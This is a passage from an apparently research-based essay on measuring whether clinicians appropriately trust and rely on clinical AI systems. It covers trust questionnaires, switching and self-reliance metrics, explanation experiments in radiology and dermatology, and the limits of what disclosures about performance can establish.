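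Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with clinicians. The nearest work is a pilot study from October 2026, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, which followed the trust of a mostly nursing sample through 21 successive cases, some with wrong recommendations, but did not compare feedback with explanation. Whether a couple wants a second date is easy to establish, but clinicians on a ward would often have to judge an alert without knowing the right answer. A patient who gets antibiotics after a sepsis alert and recovers may have had sepsis or may never have needed the drugs.

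### How far performance leads, and what purpose is for

Information about performance affects lay people's trust most, at least when the alternatives include a poor system. Information about process has less effect, and the effect varies by type. Representative training data had a moderate effect, external validation a small one, and explanations of the model no reliable effect. It's reasonable to expect performance to matter most to clinicians too, but how much more it matters is unknown, and the Australian professionals clearly valued explanations. The strep throat study, the only clinician experiment so far to compare how performance figures and explanations affect trust, found no significant difference between them.

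Purpose comes last mainly because hardly anyone has tested it. It would probably come last in a fair test as well, but that would be a poor reason to leave it off a label. A statement of purpose should lower trust for some patients and leave it unchanged for the rest. Suppose one patient in 20 on a ward falls outside the group the system was designed for, and a nurse who learns this lowers her trust from 4 to 1 out of 5 for those patients. Her average trust falls by only 0.15 points. That is smaller than the quarter-point effects that Kim and colleagues' trial of 420 physicians could just rule out, so a trial of that size could easily find no effect, even though the statement had lowered her trust for exactly the patients for whom the system is least likely to work.

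Performance figures depend on purpose in the same way. A sensitivity of 90% describes how a tool performed on the patients it was tested on. In Benda and colleagues' example, a nurse has an adult sepsis tool and a feverish toddler. She would be worse off knowing the 90% without knowing that it came from adults, because the figure would give her a reason to trust the alert for a patient the tool wasn't meant for. A single question about trust in "the system" would not detect this misplaced trust. Questionnaires that score purpose, process and performance separately come closer, but researchers would also have to ask about particular patients, including some outside the intended group.

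## How can one tell whether trust is appropriate?

A trust rating alone can't show whether clinicians trust a system appropriately. If a nurse on the low-risk ward and one in the high-risk unit both rate their trust in the sepsis alert 4 out of 5, at least one of them is probably mistaken, because the alert is right far more often in the high-risk unit. A rise in both ratings from 3 to 4 wouldn't show whether their trust was appropriate either.

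To find out whether clinicians' trust in an AI system is appropriate, researchers have to compare what the clinicians did in each case with what they should have done. They still need questionnaires to learn whether a description of the system changed clinicians' attitudes, but questionnaires have problems too.

### Trust questionnaires

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most popular one in 2000, for automated systems in general. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "I am wary of the system". Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the answers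 to the unfavourable statements and average all 12.

Scharowski and colleagues tested this approach on 1,485 people who observed interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A single score fitted the answers poorly, while separate scores for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. A nurse can feel both if she is confident that the alert catches most cases but wary of its false alarms. If she gives 6 to all 12 statements, her average after the reversal is 4.3. A colleague with no strong feelings who gives 4 to everything averages 4.0, so the single score hardly distinguishes them.

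One of the favourable statements, "I am familiar with the system", is a particular problem for research on disclosure, because tutorials are meant to make clinicians familiar with a system. If a clinician's rating of that statement rises from 2 to 6 and the other 11 ratings stay the same, the average rises by a third of a point, which a researcher could easily report as a small gain in trust.

Questionnaire scores are higher for systems that perform better, provided people know how well the systems perform. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) gave 270 people a story in which a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan or a medical diagnosis app had served them either well or badly. Scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the systems that had done well, a very large difference. But participants did not have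 to work out how good the system was, because the story described its performance. A clinician who reads an inflated accuracy figure would presumably give a trust score that matches the inflated figure.

A questionnaire that Chancey and colleagues published in 2017 looks like a better choice for research on purpose, process and performance. They adapted it from an older one by Madsen and Gregor to fit Lee and See's theory, and it gives a separate score for each of the three. But the purpose score comes from statements that Madsen and Gregor wrote to measure faith in a system, and a nurse can have faith in an alert without knowing which patients its designers had in mind.

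If Jian's and Chancey's questionnaires measured the same attitude, it would matter little which one a researcher picked. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, using answers from 129 undergraduates who had filled in both during four flight-simulator experiments with an imperfect warning system. Factor analysis examines whether answers to different questions rise and fall together, as they should if the questions measure the same thing. The two questionnaires were only weakly related. Jian's trust statements predicted all three of Chancey's scores to a small or medium extent, and Jian's distrust statements predicted none of them.

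The choice of questionnaire also changed what some of the experiments found. In one, Chancey's questionnaire showed lower trust when the flying task was harder, but Jian's did not. In another, Jian's showed higher trust among participants with three tasks than among those with two, but Chancey's showed no difference. Two teams using different questionnaires could therefore give the same leaflet to the same nurses and disagree about whether it raised trust. The participants were students, and the warnings failed at random, whereas a real alert's failures usually have a cause. Still, a warning system that sometimes raises false alarms has a good deal in common with a sepsis alert.

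Many researchers use neither questionnaire. In *Factors Associated With Professionals’ Context-Specific Trust in AI-Based Screening*, professionals who assess children for autism gave a single trust rating from 1 to 7 after each video. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a nursing pilot study with 21 cases, calculated a trust score by averaging three answers about how much the clinician trusted the AI, how transparent it seemed, and how likely the clinician was to act on its advice. Such an average would be a poor test of disclosure, because a good explanation makes an AI seem more transparent, which would raise the score even if the clinician trusted the AI no more than before. The pilot study did record separately whether clinicians accepted or rejected each recommendation, which avoids the common mistake of treating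 reported trust as the same thing as following advice.

### Switching and holding firm

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Counting how often clinicians do each isn't enough to measure it, because a clinician may agree with the system without relying on it. If a nurse already thinks a patient has sepsis when the alert fires, and she calls the doctor, nobody can tell whether she relied on the alert or her own judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states as a general rule that researchers can't infer reliance when a person's first answer matches the AI's advice.

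Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, accordingly count only the cases where the two differ. On a yes-or-no question, one of them must then be right. If the clinician was wrong, she ought to switch, and if she was right, she ought to hold firm. This gives two measures:

relative AI reliance = cases where the clinician was wrong, the AI was right and she switched / all cases where she was wrong and the AI was right

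relative self-reliance = cases where the clinician was right, the AI was wrong and she held firm / all cases where she was right and the AI was wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1. A low value for the first indicates under-reliance on the AI, and a low value for the second indicates over-reliance. Neither means much alone, because a clinician who accepts all advice scores 1 for AI reliance and 0 for self-reliance, while one who ignores all advice scores 0 and 1. Only someone who can tell good advice from bad scores high on both. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will reach 1 on both in practice, since some of an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could notice.

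Trust can raise one measure while lowering the other. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 199 lay people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Those who trusted the AI more were slightly more likely to take its correct advice and slightly less likely to resist its wrong advice.

### One hundred patients

In an invented example, a clinician answers the same yes-or-no question about 100 patients, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Before she sees the advice, she and the AI are both right about 60 patients, only the AI is right about 20, only the clinician is right about 15, and neither is right about 5. Alone, then, she is right about 75 patients and the AI about 80. The example assumes that she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

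The hospital then gives her a description of the AI that raises her trust from 3 to 4 out of 5. Before reading it, she switched to the AI's answer in 8 of the 20 cases where only the AI was right, and in 2 of the 15 where only she was right. After reading it, on a similar set of patients, she switches in 16 of the 20 and 12 of the 15.

| First answers | Patients | Right in the end, before disclosure | Right in the end, after disclosure |
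|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Only the clinician right | 15 | 13 | 3 |
| Neither right | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 81 | 79 |

Her trust in the AI has risen, and she now agrees with it on 93 patients instead of 75. Her relative AI reliance has doubled from 40% to 80%. But she gets two more patients wrong than before. Her extra trust led her to correct eight mistakes and make ten new ones, because her relative self-reliance fell from 87% to 20%. A study that reported only her trust, agreement or relative AI reliance would make the description look like a success.

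The two measures also show, as the totals do not, that she lost her ability to tell right advice from wrong. Before the description, she switched for 40% of the right advice and 13% of the wrong advice, so she had some ability to tell them apart. Afterwards she switches for 80% of each, so whether the AI is right no longer affects whether she believes it. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as a person and an AI together outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone. With 81 right answers before the description, she did better than the AI alone, but with 79 afterwards she does worse.

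Accuracy alone is not a safe measure either, because it depends on the mix of cases. Suppose only the AI had been right for 25 patients and only the clinician for 10, and she had switched at the same rates as before. Her correct answers would have risen from about 79 to 82. The description would have improved her accuracy even though it left her unable to spot the AI's mistakes, and the harm would show only when the AI got worse or was used on patients it was not built for.

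### Several ways to count over-reliance

Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure of appropriate trust. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, noted that people often confuse it with appropriate reliance. Degachi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), in *Practising Appropriate Trust in Human-Centred AI Design*, mentioned more than ten related concepts. One commonly cited definition is essentially Lee and See's calibration, but researchers still have to decide how to measure it.

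The same disagreement affects reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively. Ten judged people by their final answers after right and wrong advice, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two measured whether the AI's influence had made decisions better or worse overall. Over-reliance alone can be calculated with several formulas, and the table applies three of them to the clinician with 100 patients.

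| Over-reliance as a share of | Before disclosure | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 cases with wrong advice, counting every wrong final answer | 35% | 85% |
| The 15 cases with wrong advice where her first answer was right, counting switches | 13% | 80% |
| All 35 cases where she and the AI first disagreed, counting switches to wrong advice | 6% | 34% |

All three formulas detect the harm, but a reader who finds 34% in one paper and 80% in another could conclude that the second group of clinicians was far more gullible, even though both groups behaved identically. The top-row formula also attributes to the AI five errors the clinician would have made without it. The middle row is the most informative for a study of disclosure because it counts only cases where wrong advice could have misled the clinician.

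*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025), a review of three decades of research, reports no consensus on how to quantify the level of clinician trust that would produce the most accurate decisions. The example suggests why a single level is hard to name. The clinician with a trust score of 3 out of 5 did well because she doubted the AI in many of the right cases, but another clinician with the same score might doubt it in the wrong ones.

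### Running the experiment

To measure how often clinicians switch to the AI's answer or keep their own, researchers must record each clinician's answer before showing the AI's advice. Psychologists have long studied advice from human experts this way, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used the method at least in part. A test of disclosure would also need cases in which the AI is wrong. To separate the effect of the information from that of practice, it would need a randomly chosen group of clinicians who get no information about the AI. Researchers would then compare relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance in the two groups.

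Asking clinicians for an answer before they see the AI's advice changes the task. A clinician may cling to her first answer, which would lower her relative AI reliance, but having thought the case through may also help her notice wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that clinging to first answers explains why participants who saw no explanations followed correct advice in only about 30% of the cases they had first got wrong. On a ward, a sepsis alert often fires before the nurse has considered sepsis, so an experiment of this kind could make her look more independent than she is.

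Researchers could show the advice without first asking for the clinician's own answer, but then they would have to estimate what each clinician would have decided alone. Schemmer and colleagues suggest doing this with a statistical model built from answers that people gave without the AI, and acknowledge that this is also an approximation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a different theory, comparing people with the best possible combination of their own knowledge and the AI's, but it also assumes access to the person's own prediction before the advice.

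Trust in good systems is also hard to test, because they make few mistakes. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a clinician is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, only 4 cases in 100 will combine wrong advice with a right first answer. A clinician who works through 25 cases will have, on average, one chance to keep a right answer despite wrong advice. Researchers therefore often choose cases on which the AI makes more errors. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they picked 16 reviews on which it was right half the time.

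That solution causes problems in an experiment about disclosure. If a leaflet gives the accuracy as 86% and the AI then fails on every other case, the leaflet is false for the cases in the experiment, and a clinician who notices will sensibly stop believing it. If the leaflet gives 50%, the experiment tests a description that no hospital would print. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this by giving participants no specific performance figure, but a study of performance figures has to give one. It could instead keep the errors at their natural rate and recruit more people. With 100 clinicians judging 25 cases each, there would be about 100 chances to hold firm against wrong advice, enough to compare two groups roughly but not to judge any individual.

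Few researchers have tried to recruit 100 clinicians, partly because it is expensive. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, mostly people paid to do tasks online. Lay people are a poor substitute for clinicians because relative self-reliance depends on having knowledge of one's own.

### Do reliance measures mislead in clinical work?

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that judging clinical AI systems by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task ("TRAP") gives a distorted picture of how clinicians use them. These measures all assume that the clinician is answering the same question as the AI and either accepts or rejects its answer.

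Clinical decisions often don't work that way. A nurse who sees a sepsis alert might check the patient again in half an hour instead of calling the doctor or dismissing the alert. Clinicians may also follow part of a recommendation, depending on how urgent the case is. The AI's role can also differ between experiments and practice. In an experiment, clinicians consider the advice because the researchers show it to them, but on a ward it may appear after the doctor has ordered the treatment, when it is useless.

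Even wrong advice can have good effects that an experiment doesn't record. Studies finding that incorrect diagnoses "mislead" clinicians usually measure only the clinician's diagnosis, but a doubtful diagnosis might lead a doctor to order a test or see the patient again sooner. A system can also be useful in ways its designers didn't plan, as when clinicians use its explanation to talk to a patient or justify a decision to a colleague.

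This criticism has some force in the example of the 100 patients, because the clinician's 12 switches to wrong advice all count equally. Taking a blood sample from a healthy patient does little harm, but a septic patient who is sent home might die. A description of the AI that led to many minor mistakes but prevented a few deadly ones could be worth having, even if it lowered her relative self-reliance.

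The best reply comes from Sivaraman and colleagues themselves, who would keep measures of trust and reliance but make the experiments more realistic and also measure clinicians' later tasks and final goals. For example, radiologists could write their diagnosis in their own words, as they do for real patients, instead of clicking to accept one.

The two measures can still be used after this change, because neither requires a yes-or-no answer. Researchers could ask the nurse what she plans to do before and after the alert, and have experienced clinicians who don't know what the alert advised judge whether each plan was acceptable. Holding firm would then mean keeping an acceptable plan despite bad advice, and switching would mean replacing an unacceptable plan after good advice. A nurse who decided to check again in half an hour would get credit if the judges thought that reasonable. The judges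 could also rate how dangerous each bad plan was. This would take more work than counting clicks, and the judges would sometimes disagree.

The objection is also weaker for some systems than for others. The simple reliance measures fit reasonably well when the AI and the clinician answer the same question, as when MedAssist recommended for or against a referral. They fit worst when the AI's output only prompts the clinician to look more closely, as with a sepsis alert. Sivaraman and colleagues also warn against carrying results from one role to another, so a label that helped radiologists avoid following an X-ray program's mistakes might not help a nurse responding to an alert. *Over-Relying on Reliance* is a position paper that draws on its authors' own projects and on earlier studies, and it reports no comparison in which reliance measures picked the worse of two systems.

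## Do informed clinicians follow the system at the right times?

In most experiments that count correct and incorrect AI advice separately, clinicians follow correct advice more often, but they still accept a lot of incorrect advice and reject a lot of correct advice. Explaining each output can make correct advice more persuasive, and sometimes does the same for incorrect advice. Researchers have hardly tested whether reading a description of a system before using it helps clinicians tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

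### Explanations can support wrong advice too

The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Only two took place in real clinical settings, and in 12 the researchers controlled the AI's advice. Thirteen analysed right and wrong advice separately.

According to the review's abstract, explanations increased clinicians' trust but could also increase their trust in wrong recommendations. The individual results are more mixed. Of ten studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' attitudes, four found more trust, three found less and three found no effect. Of thirteen that measured performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse with explanations.

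Whether the AI's advice was right or wrong explains some of the disagreement among the studies. In two studies, explanations lowered trust when the advice was wrong, as a hospital would want. In three others, clinicians performed worse when the AI was wrong because explanations made its advice easier to accept. One of those three also found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept right advice, so they seem to have made the AI more convincing whether it was right or wrong.

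Another of the 45 studies examined this more closely in a randomised experiment with 220 physicians in the United States, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes drawn around the parts of the image the AI's answer was based on, while others saw the X-ray beside a typical example of the condition the AI had named.

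| Explanation | Right diagnoses when the AI was right | Right diagnoses when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical example | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped when the AI was right. When it was wrong, physicians reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time with either explanation, with no significant difference between the two. Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that they were checking it less. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they felt in their diagnoses, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behavior.

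The experiment can't show how many of the wrong diagnoses the AI caused, because the researchers did not record what physicians thought before they saw the advice. Some X-rays were hard to diagnose even with correct advice. When the AI correctly pointed out a rib fracture, physicians got the diagnosis wrong almost half the time. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the results only compare two explanations.

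Each piece of advice in the X-ray experiment also came with a confidence figure between 65% and 94%. The researchers chose these figures at random, so physicians could not have used them to spot the AI's mistakes, but the figures influenced them anyway. When the advice was right, the boxes helped the non-radiologists only if the stated confidence was high, and helped the radiologists only if it was low. A real system's confidence figures should reflect its accuracy to some degree, so they may be more useful, but they can still mislead. In one study in the scoping review, showing the AI's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the AI was highly certain.

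*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) reports a breast cancer experiment in which adding more detail to each AI output did not help. Twenty-eight clinicians, most of them radiologists, classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant with an AI that was 81% accurate. They judged ten images without the AI and ten with each of four displays. The simplest display gave only the AI's answer. The second added a probability for each category, the third added the tumour's location, and the fourth marked areas of high and low confidence within that location.

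In Rezaeian and colleagues' study, none of the information added to the AI's answer changed clinicians' trust significantly. Their accuracy was about 74% with the answer alone and with the probabilities, but about 67% with the two fullest displays. They also took longer over the fullest display and found it harder to understand. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so tiredness or a harder set of images could explain the drop. The study did not separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so clinicians may have rejected more right answers or accepted more wrong ones. They agreed with the AI slightly less often with the fullest display, which makes rejecting right answers a little more likely.

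### Fluent explanations and medical training

Explanations are probably most dangerous to people who can't check them. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, who looked at photographs of skin conditions. Everyone saw an AI's prediction and its confidence. Some groups saw only these, while others also saw a heat map, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model.

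The lay people had to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and the AI classified 10 of their 12 images correctly. When it was right, the written explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. When it was wrong, the written explanation lowered accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6. The written explanation helped more on average only because the AI was usually right. It added 4.8 points to the gain from a right prediction and 6.5 points to the loss from a wrong one, so if the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time, lay people would have done better with the prediction alone.

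The physicians had the harder task of naming up to three diagnoses for each image, and the AI was right about 79% of the time. Working alone, the physicians got their first diagnosis right for 11.5% of the images. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the prediction alone raised their accuracy by 25.8 points and the written explanation by 17.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the written explanation brought physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy, which might help them decide when to ask for a second opinion.

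Xu and colleagues describe the experienced physicians as resilient, because they benefited whether or not the AI was right. But wrong advice can lower accuracy only on images a physician would otherwise have got right, and there were few of these. Each physician saw two or three images with wrong advice. If they were no better at those images than at the rest, wrong advice could have turned only about 44 right answers into wrong ones across the whole study. The physicians might have looked much less resilient on a task they were good at.

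Wrong AI advice affected physicians as well as lay people, and both did worse when they saw it before forming their own view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the university department of one of the researchers, reports that the influence of fluent explanations falls sharply with clinical training but does not disappear. A hospital might protect its staff somewhat by having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. But one study in the scoping review found that clinicians performed better overall when they saw the advice first, so the order may involve a trade-off between catching errors and benefiting from good advice.

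### How often clinicians switch

Three other studies show how well clinicians tell right advice from wrong, but none varied the information clinicians got about the system. Two of them provide the data to calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which count only cases where the clinician and the AI initially disagreed.

In Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience classified images of skin lesions. They switched to the AI's answer slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right. They gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one 10% of the time (relative AI reliance), and a right answer for the AI's wrong one 14% of the time (a relative self-reliance of 86%).

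The paper also reports that the dermatologists relied more on right advice than on wrong advice, but the effect was very small. The two findings probably differ because they count different cases. Either way, the dermatologists had little ability to tell right advice from wrong. Those more inclined to trust technology trusted and relied on the AI more, while those with more medical experience relied on it less.

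*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) studied Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the oesophagus that can lead to cancer. Twenty-two endoscopists watched 96 videos with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. According to the abstract, the endoscopists disregarded correct advice in 16% of cases and changed 9% of initially correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

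The 16% is a share of all 1,034 assessments in the paper's tables, and in most of those the endoscopist was right from the start. The abstract misdescribes the 9%. In the tables, endoscopists changed their diagnosis 122 times, and in 11 of those changes (9%) they went from right to wrong although the AI was right. In another 20, they went from right to wrong after the AI gave wrong advice. When the endoscopist and the AI were both right at first, the endoscopist switched to a wrong answer less than 2% of the time.

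The same tables contain the counts needed to calculate the reliance measures. The endoscopists were initially wrong and the AI right in 240 assessments, and they switched in 86. They were initially right and the AI wrong in 70, and they switched in 20.

The third study is the pilot, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Its 59 nurses and 9 physicians accepted or rejected each recommendation without first giving their own diagnosis.

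| Study | What counts as following | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | Switching to the AI's answer | 10% (139 of 1,384) | 14% (82 of 569) |
| Roser and colleagues | Switching to the AI's answer | 36% (86 of 240) | 29% (20 of 70) |
| *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* | Accepting the recommendation | 84% (568 of 680) | 50% (374 of 748) |

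The nurses and physicians in the pilot look much better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but their percentages aren't comparable with the others. Those percentages include cases where the clinician would have agreed with the AI anyway, which are more common when the AI is right. The clinicians also rated their trust about three-quarters of a point lower on a seven-point scale when the recommendation was wrong. They had some sense that something was off, but still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. They had plenty of reason to become suspicious, because the researchers told them after every case whether the AI had been right, and it was wrong in 11 of the 21 cases.

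Endoscopists did better in an earlier experiment, *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (2022). They followed the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong, and its good advice helped more than its bad advice harmed.

In both studies that measured switching, the clinicians would have been right more often if they had always followed the AI. The dermatologists gained 139 right answers by switching and lost 82, a net gain of 57. Following the AI every time would have gained them 1,384 and lost them 569, a net gain of 815. The endoscopists were right in 69% of assessments without the AI and 74% with it, while the AI was right in 85%. Roser and colleagues suggest that blind trust would have made about 16% more assessments right, but their tables imply about 11%, because the endoscopists would have lost the 55 cases in which they were right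 and the AI was wrong.

That is a weak argument for blind trust in a clinic. More than half of the Barrett's videos showed cancer or precancerous changes, which are much rarer in routine examinations, so an AI that does well on these videos may raise many false alarms elsewhere. Clinicians who always follow the AI also can't notice when it gets worse. But in these two studies, under-reliance led to more wrong answers than over-reliance, so information that only made clinicians more cautious about following the AI would have made their results worse.

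The expert endoscopists were no better at following the system at the right times. The four experts followed correct advice less often than the others (28% of the time against 38%) and followed wrong advice about as often (28% against 29%). Four people are too few for a firm conclusion, and in two studies in the scoping review experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice.

### Limitations disclosed before use

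All the explanations discussed so far came with individual outputs. The only experiment here that varied what people learned beforehand used lay participants. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a preregistered study by Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), 418 adults in the United Kingdom rated an AI's predictions for 15 skin lesions. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had mattered most.

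Each participant first went through one of five randomly assigned introductions. One had no examples, and three showed examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The fifth showed both and also disclosed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer.

The examples made no significant difference to trust. Surprisingly, disclosing the weakness raised trust in the individual predictions to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 among people who saw no examples. Perhaps the candour impressed participants, or perhaps the longer introduction made the system seem more thoroughly tested. The disclosure made no significant difference to trust in the system as a whole once the researchers had accounted for participants' general trust in AI and other differences between them.

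Ventura and colleagues also measured calibration, as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's actual performance. Disclosing the weakness changed calibration for ratings of single predictions, but only on three of the six performance measures. The set of 15 cases that participants saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, while the introductions added about 3%. The researchers conclude that participants noticed how well the AI was doing.

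Much of that 31% could come from how calibration is calculated. Suppose everyone gives a trust rating of 70%, whatever they see. If the AI was right 60% of the time in one set of cases and 90% in another, the first group will be 10 points off and the second 20 points off. The set of cases will then explain much of the difference in calibration, even though nobody adjusted their trust to the AI's accuracy. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the raw trust ratings, which supports this reading. People also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

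The study provides little evidence about reliance, because participants rated predictions and never made a diagnosis that the AI could have changed. They also could not have used the disclosed weakness to spot a bad prediction, because they saw only one version of each photograph and could not tell which predictions a small rotation would have changed.

### Given once or attached to each output

| Study | What the researchers varied | When people got it |
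|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray experiment | Type of explanation, stated confidence | With each output |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | Probabilities, tumour location, confidence | With each output |
| Xu and colleagues | Heat map, similar images or written explanation | With each output |
| Ventura and colleagues (lay people) | Examples and a disclosed weakness | Once, before use |
| Küper and colleagues | No information about the system | – |
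| Roser and colleagues | Presence of the AI | – |
| *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* | No information about the system | – |

Almost everything known about how information affects clinicians' responses to wrong AI advice concerns information attached to each output. Labels, tutorials and model cards work differently, because clinicians see them once and have to remember them.

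The scoping review reports that explanations of single outputs worked better than "global" explanations, which it defines as covering a model's architecture and overall performance. But one of the two studies behind this finding, the chest X-ray experiment, compared two kinds of case-by-case information. Its "global" explanation was the typical example image, and physicians saw a new one with every X-ray. All the physicians read beforehand that the AI was about as good as experts, so the effect of that information is unknown.

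The review also mentions two results about information given once. In one study, teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust. In another, sharing the system's performance figures raised it. Neither result shows whether clinicians became better at rejecting wrong advice. The Dutch lung nodule study found no difference between two tutorials, but it had no group without a tutorial.

There is reason to expect the two kinds of information to help clinicians in different ways. The invented clinician from the previous section is right about 75 of 100 patients on her own. She and the AI disagree about 35 of them, and the AI is right about 20 of those and wrong about 15. If a label states only that the AI is right 80% of the time, it doesn't help her tell which of the 35 disagreements the AI is right about. Her best option is then to follow the AI every time, which makes her right about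 80 patients.

Suppose the system also marks doubtful outputs, and that the mark appears on 12 of the 15 wrong answers and 3 of the 20 right ones. If she switches only when there is no mark, she gains 17 right answers, loses 3, and ends up right about 89 patients. The mark helps because it separates good advice from bad. But somebody has to tell her what the mark means before she starts.

The Barrett's study contains a possible sign of this kind. The AI's highlighting sometimes stayed steady on the screen for more than three seconds and sometimes flickered. It was steady for 82% of the times endoscopists changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one, but for only about 38% of the times they changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one. A tutorial could tell endoscopists to be wary of flickering highlights, and researchers could test whether those who had been told this were better at judging when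 to follow the AI. Roser and colleagues recommend training on common failures but did not test it.

Clinicians who are told once where a system fails can also tell good advice from bad without a mark on each piece of advice, as long as the failures are described by something they can see, such as the patient's age. Statements of purpose are the obvious place for such information. The weakness that Ventura and colleagues disclosed was not described in this way.

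None of the seven experiments in the table varied information about purpose, so none tested purpose, process and performance information together. Purpose is also missing from the factors that the scoping review found in its 45 studies. Kim and colleagues' trial of MedAssist comes closest to testing the three together, but it did not compare how physicians responded to right and wrong recommendations.

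## What can disclosure not establish?

Even if a hospital wrote an honest and complete description of its sepsis alert, and every nurse read and remembered it, the nurses would still not know whether a particular alert is right, whether the published error rates hold on their ward, or whether the software has changed since the description was written. Clearer wording would not help, because a description can contain only what its writers measured, on the patients they had at the time.

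### The average and the patient

A performance figure is an average over many patients. A risk score looks more personal because the system calculates it from one patient's data, but it also describes the group of patients who share the readings the model uses. A model that uses different readings puts the same patient in a different group and may give a different risk, without either model being wrong.

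*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such scores depend on developers' choices. The models estimated the chance that an ovarian tumour was malignant, which helps doctors decide whether to refer a patient for specialised surgery. The researchers varied the type of model, the handling of missing blood tests, the measurement of the tumour and the hospital that supplied the training data, which gave 594 combinations. For each combination, they trained one model on each of 100 random samples, then ran all 59,400 models on the same 100 patients.

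The models performed well on average, with a mean AUC of 0.92 to 0.93. But even when each model was trained on 10,000 patients, the middle 95% of their risk estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points for one patient. Doctors commonly act on a risk of 10% or more, and for the average patient about 11% of the models put the risk on the opposite side of that threshold from the majority. The figure was only slightly higher, at 12%, for models trained on 400 patients, so larger datasets would not solve the problem.

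A model's disclosed AUC does not establish how many patients it will correctly rule out or how many cases it will miss. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compares models on 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. Three of the models had an AUC of 0.84, but their results differed widely at the 2% risk threshold that doctors commonly use. A logistic regression correctly ruled out a clot in 31% of the patients without one and missed 2% of the clots. A neural network did so for 75% but missed 18% of the clots. A ridge regression did not rule out a clot in any patient. A hospital installs only one model, so its clinicians never see these differences.

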